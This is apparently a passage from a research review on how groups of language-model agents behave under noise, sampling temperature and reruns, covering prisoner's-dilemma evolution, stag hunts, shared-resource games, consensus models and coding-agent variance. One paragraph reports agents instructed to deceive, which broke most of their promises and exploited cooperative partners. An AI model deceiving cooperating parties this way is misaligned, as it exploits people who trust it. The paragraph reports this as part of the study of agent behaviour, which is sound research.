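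They tested this by starting training episodes from a wide range of states collected from games between different agents. Each agent still trained only with its usual partner. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, ordinary agents averaged 163 points with their usual partner and 59 with new partners, while agents trained from varied states averaged 184 and 140. Variation during training helped agents work with new partners in this game, a possibility Eschenbaum and colleagues had left open for their pricing agents.

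Gessler and colleagues concluded that Overcooked was a poor test of coordination and built OvercookedV2, which hides information from each agent and adds randomness. Training from varied starting states is not enough to make agents coordinate with new partners in OvercookedV2. On one layout, agents trained this way averaged 156 points with the partners they trained with and −17 with others.

### How far this applies to language models

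Language models usually haven't practised a test scenario, so they can't find a winning sequence by trial and error as the Brute did. But they may still succeed in a deterministic world without looking at its state. Before the first month, a model can calculate from the lake's rules that ten tons per agent is sustainable, and then repeat that catch whatever happens. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the benchmark.

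*AgentWorld* (2026) is an example of the usual arrangement. Shu, Zhang and colleagues gave teams of 3 to 20 language-model agents tasks in a role-playing game, such as mining ore and forging swords from it. The agents take turns in a fixed order, which makes the tests easier to repeat. The best of four fairly small models completed 52% of 100 tasks. On 100 variants with different goals, starting places or items, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 26%, down from 45% on the originals, and GPT-5 Mini completed 21%, down from 36%. The variants may simply be harder, so the drop doesn't show that the models had memorised the original tasks.

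Shu and colleagues also measured what share of the agents' actions contributed to success. The best model averaged 32%, but failed tasks counted as zero. Dividing by its 52% success rate gives an average of about 62% for successful tasks. A high figure would not show that agents responded to one another, because a scripted team in which one agent mines, another smelts and a third forges could also score well.

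The older problem recurs when a language model practises on the test scenario. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (language models with tools for writing and running programs) up to two hours to write a policy for a game, test it with copies of itself and revise it. The finished program then played without further help from the model. When told to maximise the score with a copy, more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with their copies, but the scores of these programs fell further when they were paired with programs from other runs.

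Results were much better when the instructions were to work well with unfamiliar partners. On one OvercookedV2 layout, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 194 points with their own partner and −30 with others. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 231 with their own partner and 218 with others, even though the model had tested them only against partners it had written itself.

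Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain this success. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard layouts, yet its programs worked better with partners from other runs than any earlier method in the comparison did. The models also wrote compatible programs for two new layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed. Shared training data may still have helped separate runs choose similar conventions. These tests varied the partners, prompts and layouts but didn't make the game itself less reliable, unlike benchmarks in which tools fail or users behave unpredictably.

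## Do groups of language-model agents behave differently when the world is unreliable?

The most direct evidence comes from Willis and colleagues, who ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma with and without action noise. They asked two language models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write complete strategies for the game in ordinary language. ChatGPT-4o then turned each strategy into a Python program. The models wrote 25 strategies under each of three instructions: to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral.

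The study used three styles of prompt. The default prompt describes the game directly. The refined prompt has the model criticise its first strategy and rewrite it. The prose prompt disguises the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and the model then adapts its plan to the game.

Each match lasted 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. In the noisy matches, every move had a 10% chance of being flipped. Without noise, the cooperative and neutral strategies behaved almost identically. Most began by cooperating and then played roughly like tit-for-tat, a strategy that can get stuck in retaliation after rare mistakes. The aggressive strategies usually began by defecting.

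### The Moran process

To find out which attitude would spread, Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population. Theirs had twelve players, each with one of the three attitudes, and repeated these steps:

1. Every player plays a match against every other player, drawing one of the 25 strategies for its attitude at random each time.
2. The program picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff.
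3. The copy replaces a player chosen at random.

The process ends when all twelve players have the same attitude, and an attitude that has died out cannot return. Willis and colleagues ran the process 100 times per setting from two starting points: a balanced population with four players of each attitude, and a mostly aggressive one with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players.

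Chance has a large influence in a population this small. If all attitudes earned the same, each of the original twelve players would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the final population. Aggression would then take over in 8/12, or 67%, of runs from the mostly aggressive start and in 33% from the balanced one. If aggressive players always earned r times as much as everyone else, i of them in a population of N would take over with probability

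(1 − r^−i) / (1 − r^−N).

If eight of the twelve players are aggressive, this gives 60% when they earn 5% less than the others, 52% when they earn 10% less, and 37% when they earn 20% less.

### Newer models, with and without noise

Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per setting. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended all aggressive, then the percentage that ended all cooperative. The remaining runs ended all neutral. The last row averages all twelve combinations of model and prompt.

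| Model and prompt | Balanced, no noise | Balanced, noise | Mostly aggressive, no noise | Mostly aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 2 / 49 | 24 / 40 | 12 / 47 | 60 / 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refined | 23 / 39 | 29 / 41 | 59 / 22 | 62 / 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 24 / 47 | 40 / 28 | 65 / 19 | 77 / 9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, refined | 4 / 70 | 25 / 42 | 28 / 46 | 60 / 19 |
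| Average of all twelve | 13 / 48 | 29 / 37 | 42 / 31 | 65 / 18 |

Aggressive outcomes became more common with noise in all twelve combinations, from both starting points. From the mostly aggressive start, aggression was already the most common outcome without noise in seven of the twelve, and it became the most common in the other five when noise was added. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the default prompt, aggression won 12% of runs from this start without noise and 60% with it. An evaluator who had tested only without noise would have concluded that the model's strategies could overcome an aggressive majority.

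From the balanced start, the most common outcome changed in seven combinations, but only three changed to aggression. The other four switched between cooperative and neutral, which means little because agents with these two attitudes behave so similarly. In one case, neutral had led by just four runs out of 500.

The earlier models followed the same pattern, with one exception. When ChatGPT-4o wrote strategies with the default prompt, noise reduced aggressive outcomes from 66% to 59% in runs that started mostly aggressive. With 100 runs per setting, chance could explain a difference of that size, but the payoffs suggest another explanation.

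### Does noise favour aggression?

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can hide aggression. In a game without noise, a player who defects after a long run of cooperation must have meant to. When noise sometimes flips moves, the defection may be an accident, so the partner has less reason to retaliate, and a mildly aggressive player may go unpunished more often.

A simpler possible explanation is that noise reduces the differences in payoff between attitudes and leaves more to chance, without giving aggression any advantage. With noise, the averages in the table are close to the starting proportions, as they would be if all attitudes earned about the same.

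We can check this for the two original models using the payoffs that Willis and colleagues report for each pair of attitudes. When the population starts mostly aggressive, an aggressive player meets seven aggressive players, two cooperative ones and two neutral ones. With ChatGPT-4o's default strategies and no noise, it earns an average of (7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26) / 11 = 1.94 points per round. A cooperative player meets eight aggressive players, one cooperative one and two neutral ones, and also earns 1.94. The next table gives the same comparison for every prompt, with the shortfall as a percentage of what a cooperative player earns.

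| Model and prompt | Aggressive players' shortfall, no noise | Shortfall, noise | Aggressive outcomes, no noise | Aggressive outcomes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 0% | 9% | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, refined | 12% | 6% | 49% | 63% |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 17% | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 18% | 10% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refined | 14% | 1% | 50% | 60% |
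| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 16% | 0% | 41% | 61% |

Aggressive players do not earn more than cooperative ones in any row. In five of the six rows, noise reduces their shortfall and they take over more often, while in the sixth it increases the shortfall and they take over less often. This supports the flattening explanation for these two models. However, the figures cover only the start of a run. As cooperative players become more common, they meet one another more often, and the aggressive players' shortfall usually grows. This helps explain why Claude's default strategies produced aggression in only 41% of noisy runs, whereas a constant 10% shortfall would give 52%.

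Masking may still partly explain why the gap narrows. It probably wasn't the main reason with Claude's default strategies, because aggressive players earned 1.51 points with or without noise, while cooperative players dropped from 1.84 to 1.68. With the prose prompt, Claude's aggressive players earned more under noise, but they gained most in matches against each other, where their average rose from 1.64 to 2.19 and there was less cooperation to exploit.

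Chance alone explains the newer models' results slightly less well. If only chance mattered, 500 runs from the mostly aggressive start would nearly always produce between 62% and 71% aggressive outcomes. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 77% with the prose prompt and 73% with the refined one, so its aggressive strategies probably had an advantage under noise. GPT-5.4 Mini's default strategies ended in aggression only 52% of the time, so its cooperative and neutral strategies kept some of their advantage.

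### How to separate the two explanations

A larger population would help separate a real advantage from chance, because small differences in payoff then affect the outcome more. By the formula above, aggressive players who earn 5% less and start as two thirds of the population take over in 60% of runs with twelve players but only 13% with 120. In a large population, aggression should therefore become rare again if noise only shrinks its disadvantage, but take over in nearly every run if noise gives it an advantage.

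Changing the population size can also change which behaviour selection favours, so the comparison would need runs with and without noise at each size. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), language models played a six-player game in which players contribute to a common pool. Within a group, players who contribute less keep more. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk of losing everything was moderate or high.

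Another test would start with two aggressive players and five of every other kind. Aggression would win 17% of the time by chance alone, so a clearly higher rate would indicate a real advantage.

Evaluators should also run the same strategies with and without noise. Zúñiga Bolívar used a different set for each condition, and the model wrote the noisy set for games in which moves can flip. The results therefore combine the effect of the flips with the effect of telling the model about them, which might lead it to write more forgiving strategies or more opportunistic ones. Running each set in both conditions would show how much each effect contributes.

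### Chinese models

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) extended the test to four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. In the May study, each company's models wrote strategies and also turned them into code, so a difference between companies could have come from programming ability. In the August study, GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the code for all the strategies.

Across the twelve combinations of model and prompt, noise raised the average share of aggressive outcomes from 42% to 68% with the mostly aggressive start and from 12.5% to 35% with the balanced start. The averages with noise are even closer to the starting proportions than the Western models' averages, but the individual results are not as close. With the mostly aggressive start, they ranged from 55% for Kimi with the refined prompt to 80% for GLM with the prose prompt, and nine of the twelve fell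 outside the range that chance alone would usually produce.

Qwen3-Max changed most. With the default prompt, its aggressive strategies almost never cooperated, which hurt them so much without noise that they won only 1% of runs from the balanced start. With noise they won 44%. If noise had only flattened the differences between strategies, they would have won about a third, as expected by chance. On average, noise removed the advantage of cooperation, but it reversed the advantage for some models and only reduced it for others.

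The difference between cooperative and neutral outcomes is less reliable. When DeepSeek V4 recoded about a tenth of the strategies as a check, the most common outcome in the noiseless, balanced population changed in five of the twelve combinations, always between cooperative and neutral. The share of aggressive outcomes changed by at most four percentage points. The check did not cover the noisy runs.

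### Agents that decide as they play

In all these experiments, the language model wrote a program before the first round and took no part in play. A program can respond to its opponent's moves, but only in the ways its author anticipated, and it can't check with its opponent whether a defection was an accident. Live agents, which call the model for each decision, can reconsider their approach and talk to one another.

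In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had live agents play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a 10% chance that each move would be flipped. The agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model. They were told that either player might occasionally take an unintended action, but not how likely this was. The agents could send one sentence per round in some games and could not communicate in others.

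In one game without messages, two agents cooperated for a few rounds until one defected to test the other. One then returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had decided that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. Messages made such breakdowns easier to repair. After both had defected, agents with no special instructions returned to cooperation 22% of the time if they could communicate and 9% if they could not.

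The same messages that can make a group more tolerant of accidents can also make it easier for dishonest agents to exploit. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In a four-player game, some agents had to clean up pollution so that everyone could harvest apples. When one deceptive agent played with three benevolent ones, messages raised its score from 3.76 to 7.13 points per round and lowered the others' scores from 2.14 to 1.38 each.

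Every game had flips, so the experiment shows how communication changes behaviour in a noisy game but not how noise changes behaviour. The deliberate defection in the silent game shows that live agents can start a feud without a flip causing it.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) isolated the response to a single disturbance. Two agents repeatedly chose a quantity, and each earned less when the other chose a larger one. After they had settled on a cooperative 3.75 each, the experimenters raised one agent's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable way to exploit a partner who stays at 3.75. The other agent retaliated with 5. In the next round, the experimenters cut the first agent's quantity to 2.5, and its partner returned to 3.75. Cooperation recovered only after this unusually generous move, which would not follow automatically from a real accident.

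### Separating what agents choose from what happens

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, come closer to a noise sweep with live agents. They tested groups from seven language models in a version of the stag hunt. In their main setting, five agents choose in turn, and the hunt succeeds if at least three choose stag. An agent that chooses stag gets 4 points if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while an agent that chooses hare gets 2 either way.

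Before each run, the program picked one to four agents at random, then reversed every choice they made during the run. The other agents saw only the reversed choice and a new justification the model wrote for it. This is closer to a permanent fault in some agents than to ordinary action noise, which would occasionally affect any agent.

Liu and colleagues recorded both the original and the reversed choices. With one faulty agent, the hunt succeeded in 97% of rounds by either count. With four, it succeeded in 12%, but it would have succeeded in 78% if the original choices had stood.

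The program's reversals therefore directly caused most of the collapse. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses three of them, only two stag hunters remain and the hunt fails. An evaluator who looked only at the outcomes would have blamed the agents for far more of the failure than they caused.

The agents became somewhat less willing to hunt stag as the number of faulty agents grew. An agent that had seen only stag choices was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one that had seen only hare, though this association doesn't establish that what the agents saw caused their choices. The five-agent setting also had no condition without faults, so it didn't measure the change from no noise to a little.

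### Random losses in a shared orchard

A disturbance has more time to spread when agents share resources, because what they take today affects what they can take later. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a simulated orchard. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain, and a tree disappears for good when someone takes its last apple.

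The experimenters removed apples at random one, two or three times per game. Each time, every apple on a tree with more than one apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being removed. A program that harvested without restraint was present throughout. Some groups could communicate, people by voice and GPT-4 agents by text.

Human groups did well at every level of disruption, with or without communication. GPT-4 groups that could not communicate did much worse as losses became larger and more frequent. Communication helped GPT-4 groups, especially at intermediate levels of disruption, but they still did badly when losses were both frequent and severe. They usually stripped the orchard bare before the end of the game, whereas people tended to leave the last apples on a tree. In a version four times as long with slower regrowth, human groups had about 60% of the trees left at the end. The experimenters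 did not run that version with GPT-4 agents because those agents had already exhausted the orchard in the shorter one.

These comparisons used a resilience score that combines the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally the players share the apples and how often they get to eat. The score is the harmonic mean of these four measures, each taken relative to a baseline from games without disruption, which gives extra weight to the worst result. If three measures match the baseline and the fourth is a quarter of it, the score is 4 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 0.57, while an ordinary average would be 0.81.

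All groups had the same baseline, taken from the middle of the four groups' results. A group that manages the orchard badly even in calm conditions therefore gets a low resilience score, so the gap between people and GPT-4 agents partly reflects ordinary overharvesting. The decline in the GPT-4 groups' scores as disruptions increased is better evidence of sensitivity to disruption. But every group played the nine scenarios in the same order, from mildest to harshest, and the agents carried memories from one to the next, so something they learned in earlier scenarios could have contributed to the decline. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer agents may cope better.

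### Groups with no margin for error

A cooperative group can be fragile because it does only just enough to succeed. In the game that Huynh and colleagues studied, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a known probability that they lose whatever they have kept. If every player contributes 2 in every round, the pool reaches exactly 120.

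Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk, and four also contributed when there was no risk. Several could identify the better-paying choice at a given risk but hardly changed their contributions. Telling agents how dangerous the world is may therefore not be enough to change what they do. When Huynh and colleagues mixed different models, a single player who stopped contributing in the last round often caused a group to fail if it had been contributing exactly the required amount, while groups that had contributed more than necessary could absorb the loss.

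Huynh and colleagues varied the risk and the partners but did not add noise to the contributions. Noise would probably matter. Without it, a group whose members always contribute 2 looks perfectly cooperative. If each contribution had a 1% chance of getting lost, that group would lose at least one of its 60 contributions in 45% of games, and would then miss its target unless someone made up the difference.

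Rehm's version of the GovSim fishery, in which capacity declines on a schedule, also removes the margin for error but does not add noise. An agent that catches less than it needs must draw on its savings, and it leaves the game when they run out. Rehm ran each version 40 times, five with each of eight models.

| Lake capacity | Nobody starves and the lake lasts | Lake lasts with at least one agent left |
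|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Declines to 65 | 5% | 20% |
| Declines to 56 | 0% | 20% |

These results are for agents that could talk but not make binding laws. The version that declines to 65 best shows how well the agents adapt, because it provides just enough fish for all five over the whole year if they save during the good months, which few groups managed to do. In the version that declines to 56, the lake can't feed everyone for the whole year, so failures there are weaker evidence about the agents.

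Letting the agents pass laws raised the first figure from 52.5% to 75% when capacity stayed at 100, but the increase was not significant after Rehm corrected for testing several outcomes. Laws made almost no difference in the declining lakes. In the harshest version, among agents that could make laws, extra time to reason and a shared reserve of 100 units each raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. Every successful group with extra reasoning time had removed members to reduce demand, while ten of the eleven successful groups with the reserve kept all five members.

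A reserve might also protect a group against random bad months. But agents would then have to keep savings without knowing when they would need them, and a steady decline does not test this.

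## How much do results vary when the environment is left alone?

Piatti and colleagues ran each setting of their fishery five times. If a lake survives in 70% of runs on average, then by chance alone a batch of five runs will have no collapses about 17% of the time and at least three about 16% of the time. An evaluator who happened to see no collapses without environment noise and at least three with it could wrongly attribute the difference to the noise.

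Some of the variation between runs comes from token sampling. Evaluators can adjust the sampling temperature, but the effect depends on the model and the task.

### Temperature and the speed of agreement

The naming game is a standard model of how a population settles on a shared word. Each agent keeps a list of words, which is empty at first. In each step, the program picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker proposes a word from its list, or a new word if the list is empty. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its list. Eventually every agent has the same single word.

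De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, used a language model to make the listener's decision. They gave the model the listener's list and the proposed word, and it answered yes or no. If it answered yes, both agents kept only that word. Otherwise, the listener added the word to its list unless it was already there. They tested three small models in populations of up to 150 agents, at eleven temperatures from 0.05 to 2.

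The model can make two kinds of mistake. It can reject a word that is on the list, which delays agreement, or accept one that isn't, which erases everything the listener had. Write π for the chance of a yes when the word is on the list and φ for the chance of a yes when it is not. The ordinary game has π = 1 and φ = 0. When only two words remain, the more common one extends its lead on average if

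3π − 2φ > 1.

| Model | π, from the lowest temperature to the highest | φ | Time to consensus as temperature rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 1, falling to 0.55 | Up to 0.5 early on at temperature 2, then declining | About four times as long |
| Mistral 7B | About 1 throughout | At most about 0.15, soon near 0 | Almost unchanged |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.75, falling to 0.30 | Near 0 throughout | Varies too much between runs to establish a trend |

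With Llama at temperature 2, the left-hand side of the condition starts at about 3 × 0.55 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.65, so neither word can keep a lead. As the agents' lists become more alike, φ falls and agreement becomes possible. A test that stopped early would find the population disordered at high temperature and ordered at low temperature, even though it would eventually reach consensus at both.

With 150 agents, Phi-3 was by contrast slowest at the lowest temperature. The agents' lists grew to more than 30 words on average, and runs had not reached consensus when the simulation ended after 175,000 steps. At temperature 2, the lists averaged fewer than four words and shrank to about one within roughly 10,000 steps. An occasional mistaken "yes" may have helped by clearing a list. Given the unfinished low-temperature runs, De Nobili and colleagues' conclusion that consensus is always reached is too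 strong.

Phi-3 also reached agreement at temperature 2, although the condition predicts it should not, since 3 × 0.30 is only 0.9. The condition strictly applies to infinite populations, and a finite one can reach agreement by chance, as in the voter model.

The question's wording may have affected all these figures. The program asked whether to "add" the proposed word to the list, although answering yes deleted every other word. A model could sensibly answer no because the word was already there. The researchers did not test other wordings, so π and φ describe each model's response to this wording.

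### Agreement without influence

Temperature can also determine how far a group agrees. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) placed agents on a square grid, each in a state called "yes" or "no". The program repeatedly picked an agent, showed the model the states of that agent's four neighbours, and asked which state it would like to have.

With Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all agents agreed at temperatures up to 0.2, but only about 60–65% chose the more common state at temperatures of 1 and above. Agreement among Phi-4-mini agents fell over a narrower range of temperatures. Mistral 7B agents still agreed almost completely at 3.2, the highest temperature shown. However, when De Nobili swapped the two labels, only about 75% of Mistral agents agreed at temperature 1.2. A complete swap should have mirrored the original result, so the model may be more sensitive to temperature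 than the original runs suggest.

The agents mostly agreed because they preferred the same word. De Nobili separated this preference from the influence of neighbours by fitting the formula

log-odds of choosing yes = 2(h + Jk),

where k is the number of neighbours in the yes state minus the number in the no state, h is the preference for yes, and J is the influence of neighbours. For Llama at the lowest temperature, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. An agent with four "no" neighbours would therefore still choose yes about 94% of the time. For Phi-4-mini, J was close to zero at every temperature, and h fell from about 2.7 to almost nothing by a temperature of about 0.3.

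These groups, like the StarCraft teams that chose actions based on elapsed time, would probably look robust to observation noise only because the agents barely used what they saw.

### When temperature hardly matters

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found much less sensitivity to temperature. Their groups usually had 50 agents, each supporting one of two opinions. At every step, a randomly chosen agent saw what all the others supported and picked an opinion. If m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, the chance of picking the first was close to

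P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority and h is their own preference.

The researchers measured this curve at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B on three pairs of opinions. The curves at the three temperatures nearly coincided, which is surprising if token sampling is the source of the randomness. For any fixed prompt, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 divides the log-odds of one answer over the other by five, so β should have been about five times smaller at 0.5.

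Much of the randomness must therefore have come from elsewhere, probably from the prompts. At every step, the program gave the agents new random names and reshuffled the list of opinions, so two agents facing the same majority read different text. Setting the temperature to zero would not remove this variation.

The result covers individual responses at fairly low temperatures, and De Marzo and colleagues did not repeat whole group simulations at all three temperatures. It is compatible with the grid experiment, which used smaller models and found that agreement among Llama agents faded mainly at temperatures above 0.2.

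### Runs vary most near a tipping point

Even at one temperature, the variation between runs can depend heavily on how a group's opinions are split at the start. De Marzo and colleagues ran Gemma 3 27B 25 times from each of seven starting splits, at temperature 0.2. The 50 agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the groups consistently settled on the first opinion. When 35 agents started with the second opinion, some runs ended near unanimity on one side and some on the other. When 45 started with it, nearly all runs stayed with it.

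With some models, whether a group reaches agreement doesn't vary between runs. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) ran groups of 50 agents 20 times with each of five models, giving the agents two options and no reason to prefer either. Groups using Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in every run, while groups using Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

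An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the variation measured in one setting applies to another. Environmental noise could also change the variation. If it moved a group from a secure majority to a tipping point, results would become less predictable even if most runs still ended the same way.

Some researchers reduce sampling noise by asking each agent several times. In *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), agents discussed maths problems and political statements for eight rounds. Each agent voted five times per round, and the program used the average. With this method, an agent that votes yes 60% of the time takes the yes side in 68% of rounds, and one that votes yes 90% of the time does so in 99%. Averaging makes the measurements steadier, but it also makes the agents more consistent than they would be if each voted only once per round.

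### Conversations that narrow at every temperature

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk to one another without a topic, task or reward. Their longest runs lasted 1,000 rounds, with three runs for each of five models.

To track what the agents talked about, the researchers converted each ten-round stretch of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They measured the distance between two embeddings as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so embeddings that point in the same direction have a distance of zero. The second half of the conversations stayed at an average distance of only 0.19 from the first ten rounds, although the agents kept introducing new words. In a separate comparison using the same questions and amount of text, human discussions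 on Reddit moved an average distance of 0.51 from where they began, compared with 0.37 for the models.

Kong and colleagues call this narrowing "semantic collapse." They tried to prevent it by changing the temperature, testing five values from 0 to 2. The table compares the results at 0 and 2 for two models.

| Measure | Phi-4, temperature 0 | Phi-4, temperature 2 | GPT-4-mini, temperature 0 | GPT-4-mini, temperature 2 |
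|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the start of the run | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Average distance between runs | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

Over the same range, the number of different words rose 36-fold for Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini. Much of the text at temperature 2 was barely coherent, with fragments of code and several languages mixed together, so word counts exaggerate how much more varied the conversations became. The distance from the start was generally greatest at intermediate temperatures.

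The runs at temperature 0 still differed from one another, considerably so for Phi-4. The agents had different names in each run. These names became part of the conversation, and later replies could preserve or enlarge the differences the names caused.

One of the 13 interventions injected random material into the conversation from outside every 30 rounds. This is the closest of them to environment noise, and it did not reliably widen the range of meanings. Only training that rewarded diversity significantly increased the distance between runs, and it did so by making each run repeat its own nonsense.

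A modest disturbance therefore does not easily stop semantic collapse. The collapse may not be a group effect, however, because a single model talking to itself showed a similar slowdown. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the results are better evidence against a large effect of the injected material than against a small one.

### Identical reruns and different decisions

Making runs exactly repeatable does not make their results dependable if different names can send a conversation in a new direction. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) tested this with committees of five agents. The committees considered 12 scenarios, each with three options, on subjects such as health, immigration and climate policy. In each of 20 rounds, every agent read the committee's current positions and recent arguments, wrote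 its own argument, and stated how strongly it favoured each option.

The researchers first removed every source of randomness they could. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on one type of graphics processor, fixed the random seeds, and had the model always choose the highest-scoring token. With these settings, exact reruns were identical throughout.

Next the researchers changed only the wording of the scenarios. Each scenario had 20 versions: the original, ten rephrasings written by an AI, and nine that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that the facts, numbers and options stayed the same.

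To measure how far the committees drifted apart, let pᵢ(t) be the average preference of committee i across the three options in round t. With R runs, the average distance between committees is

D(t) = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ ‖pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)‖,

where the sum covers every pair of runs. If one committee divides its preference 50%, 30% and 20% between the options and another divides it 40%, 40% and 20%, the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. Shimao and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20. Its slope, λ, is positive when the committees move apart and negative when they come together.

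The slope was positive in essentially all 12 scenarios, and the rewordings often changed the final recommendation. Each scenario also has a fragility score, which is one minus the share of versions that produced the most common recommendation. A score of 0.6 means the most common recommendation came from only 8 of the 20 versions. With three options, the score cannot exceed 0.65.

Discussion caused only part of the variation. The rewordings changed some decisions even when each agent gave a single independent judgment, though often fewer than after 20 rounds of discussion. The committees seem to have amplified differences that were present in the agents' first reading of the scenario.

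### What makes committees drift apart

Shimao and colleagues also tested committees of commercial models at temperature 0. They repeated each run about 20 times without changing the wording, and the runs still differed. The committees used either one model or several, and in some, each agent also had a role, such as chairing the discussion or defending individual rights. The table gives the results for one health scenario. Its last column converts λ into the growth in distance it implies between rounds 3 and 20.

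| Committee | λ | Growth in distance |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Several models, with roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Giving agents roles increased the drift when they all used the same model but reduced it when they used different models. Among committees with roles, removing the chair's role reduced the drift most in this scenario. The chair's job was to summarize the discussion, so its summaries may have carried early differences into later rounds.

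Shortening the agents' memory also lowered λ. It fell in all four scenarios tested when agents could see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, and in both scenarios tested when they could see just one. This suggests that small differences grow partly because agents repeatedly use earlier arguments. However, the memory tests used the commercial models, so they do not show that shorter memory would have protected the fully deterministic committees from the effects of rewording.

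The slope λ measures how fast the distance grows rather than how large it is, so committees that remain close can have a larger λ than committees that already disagree strongly in round 3. The distance also can't exceed √2 (about 1.41), so exponential growth must eventually stop. Shimao and colleagues therefore treat λ as a practical index of instability and do not claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense. The deterministic result also comes from one small model.

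A fixed seed lets someone else reproduce a committee's decision, but it doesn't make the decision robust. The committee might have decided differently if the same scenario had used bullet points.

A common way to test the effect of noise is to run an evaluation with and without it, using the same seed. Once the first disturbance changes a word in the agents' prompts, everything they write afterwards may change, even if the disturbance was trivial. A different decision in one pair of runs is therefore weak evidence that noise matters. Evaluators can get a better baseline by also making harmless changes to the wording and checking whether noise changes the decision more often than those changes do.

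### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

The largest of these rerun studies tested agents that work alone. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) used 500 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent tries to resolve a reported issue in real software and automated tests check the result. They combined three models with two temperatures and two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools), and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

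The gap between the best and worst of a combination's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks on one scaffold at temperature 0.6. Someone who ran it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a five-point improvement.

Chance alone is enough to explain a spread of this size. If Qwen3-32B had a 23.9% chance of solving each task independently, the standard deviation of its score would be √(0.239 × 0.761 / 500), or 1.9 points. The measured standard deviation was 1.4 points, probably lower because some tasks are so easy or so hard for a model that the result is almost always the same.

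Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. For Qwen3-32B on the other scaffold, the standard deviation was 0.7 points at temperature 0.6 and 1.2 points at temperature 0, though ten runs are too few to show that the variation increased. Choosing temperature 0 for repeatability could also underestimate how well a model performs at its recommended setting. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0.

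With DeepSWE-preview, two attempts at the same task diverged early, typically at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one example at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens in two attempts at changing a component of the web framework Django. One attempt then continued with "Let me search", searched a single file, and put the new code in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

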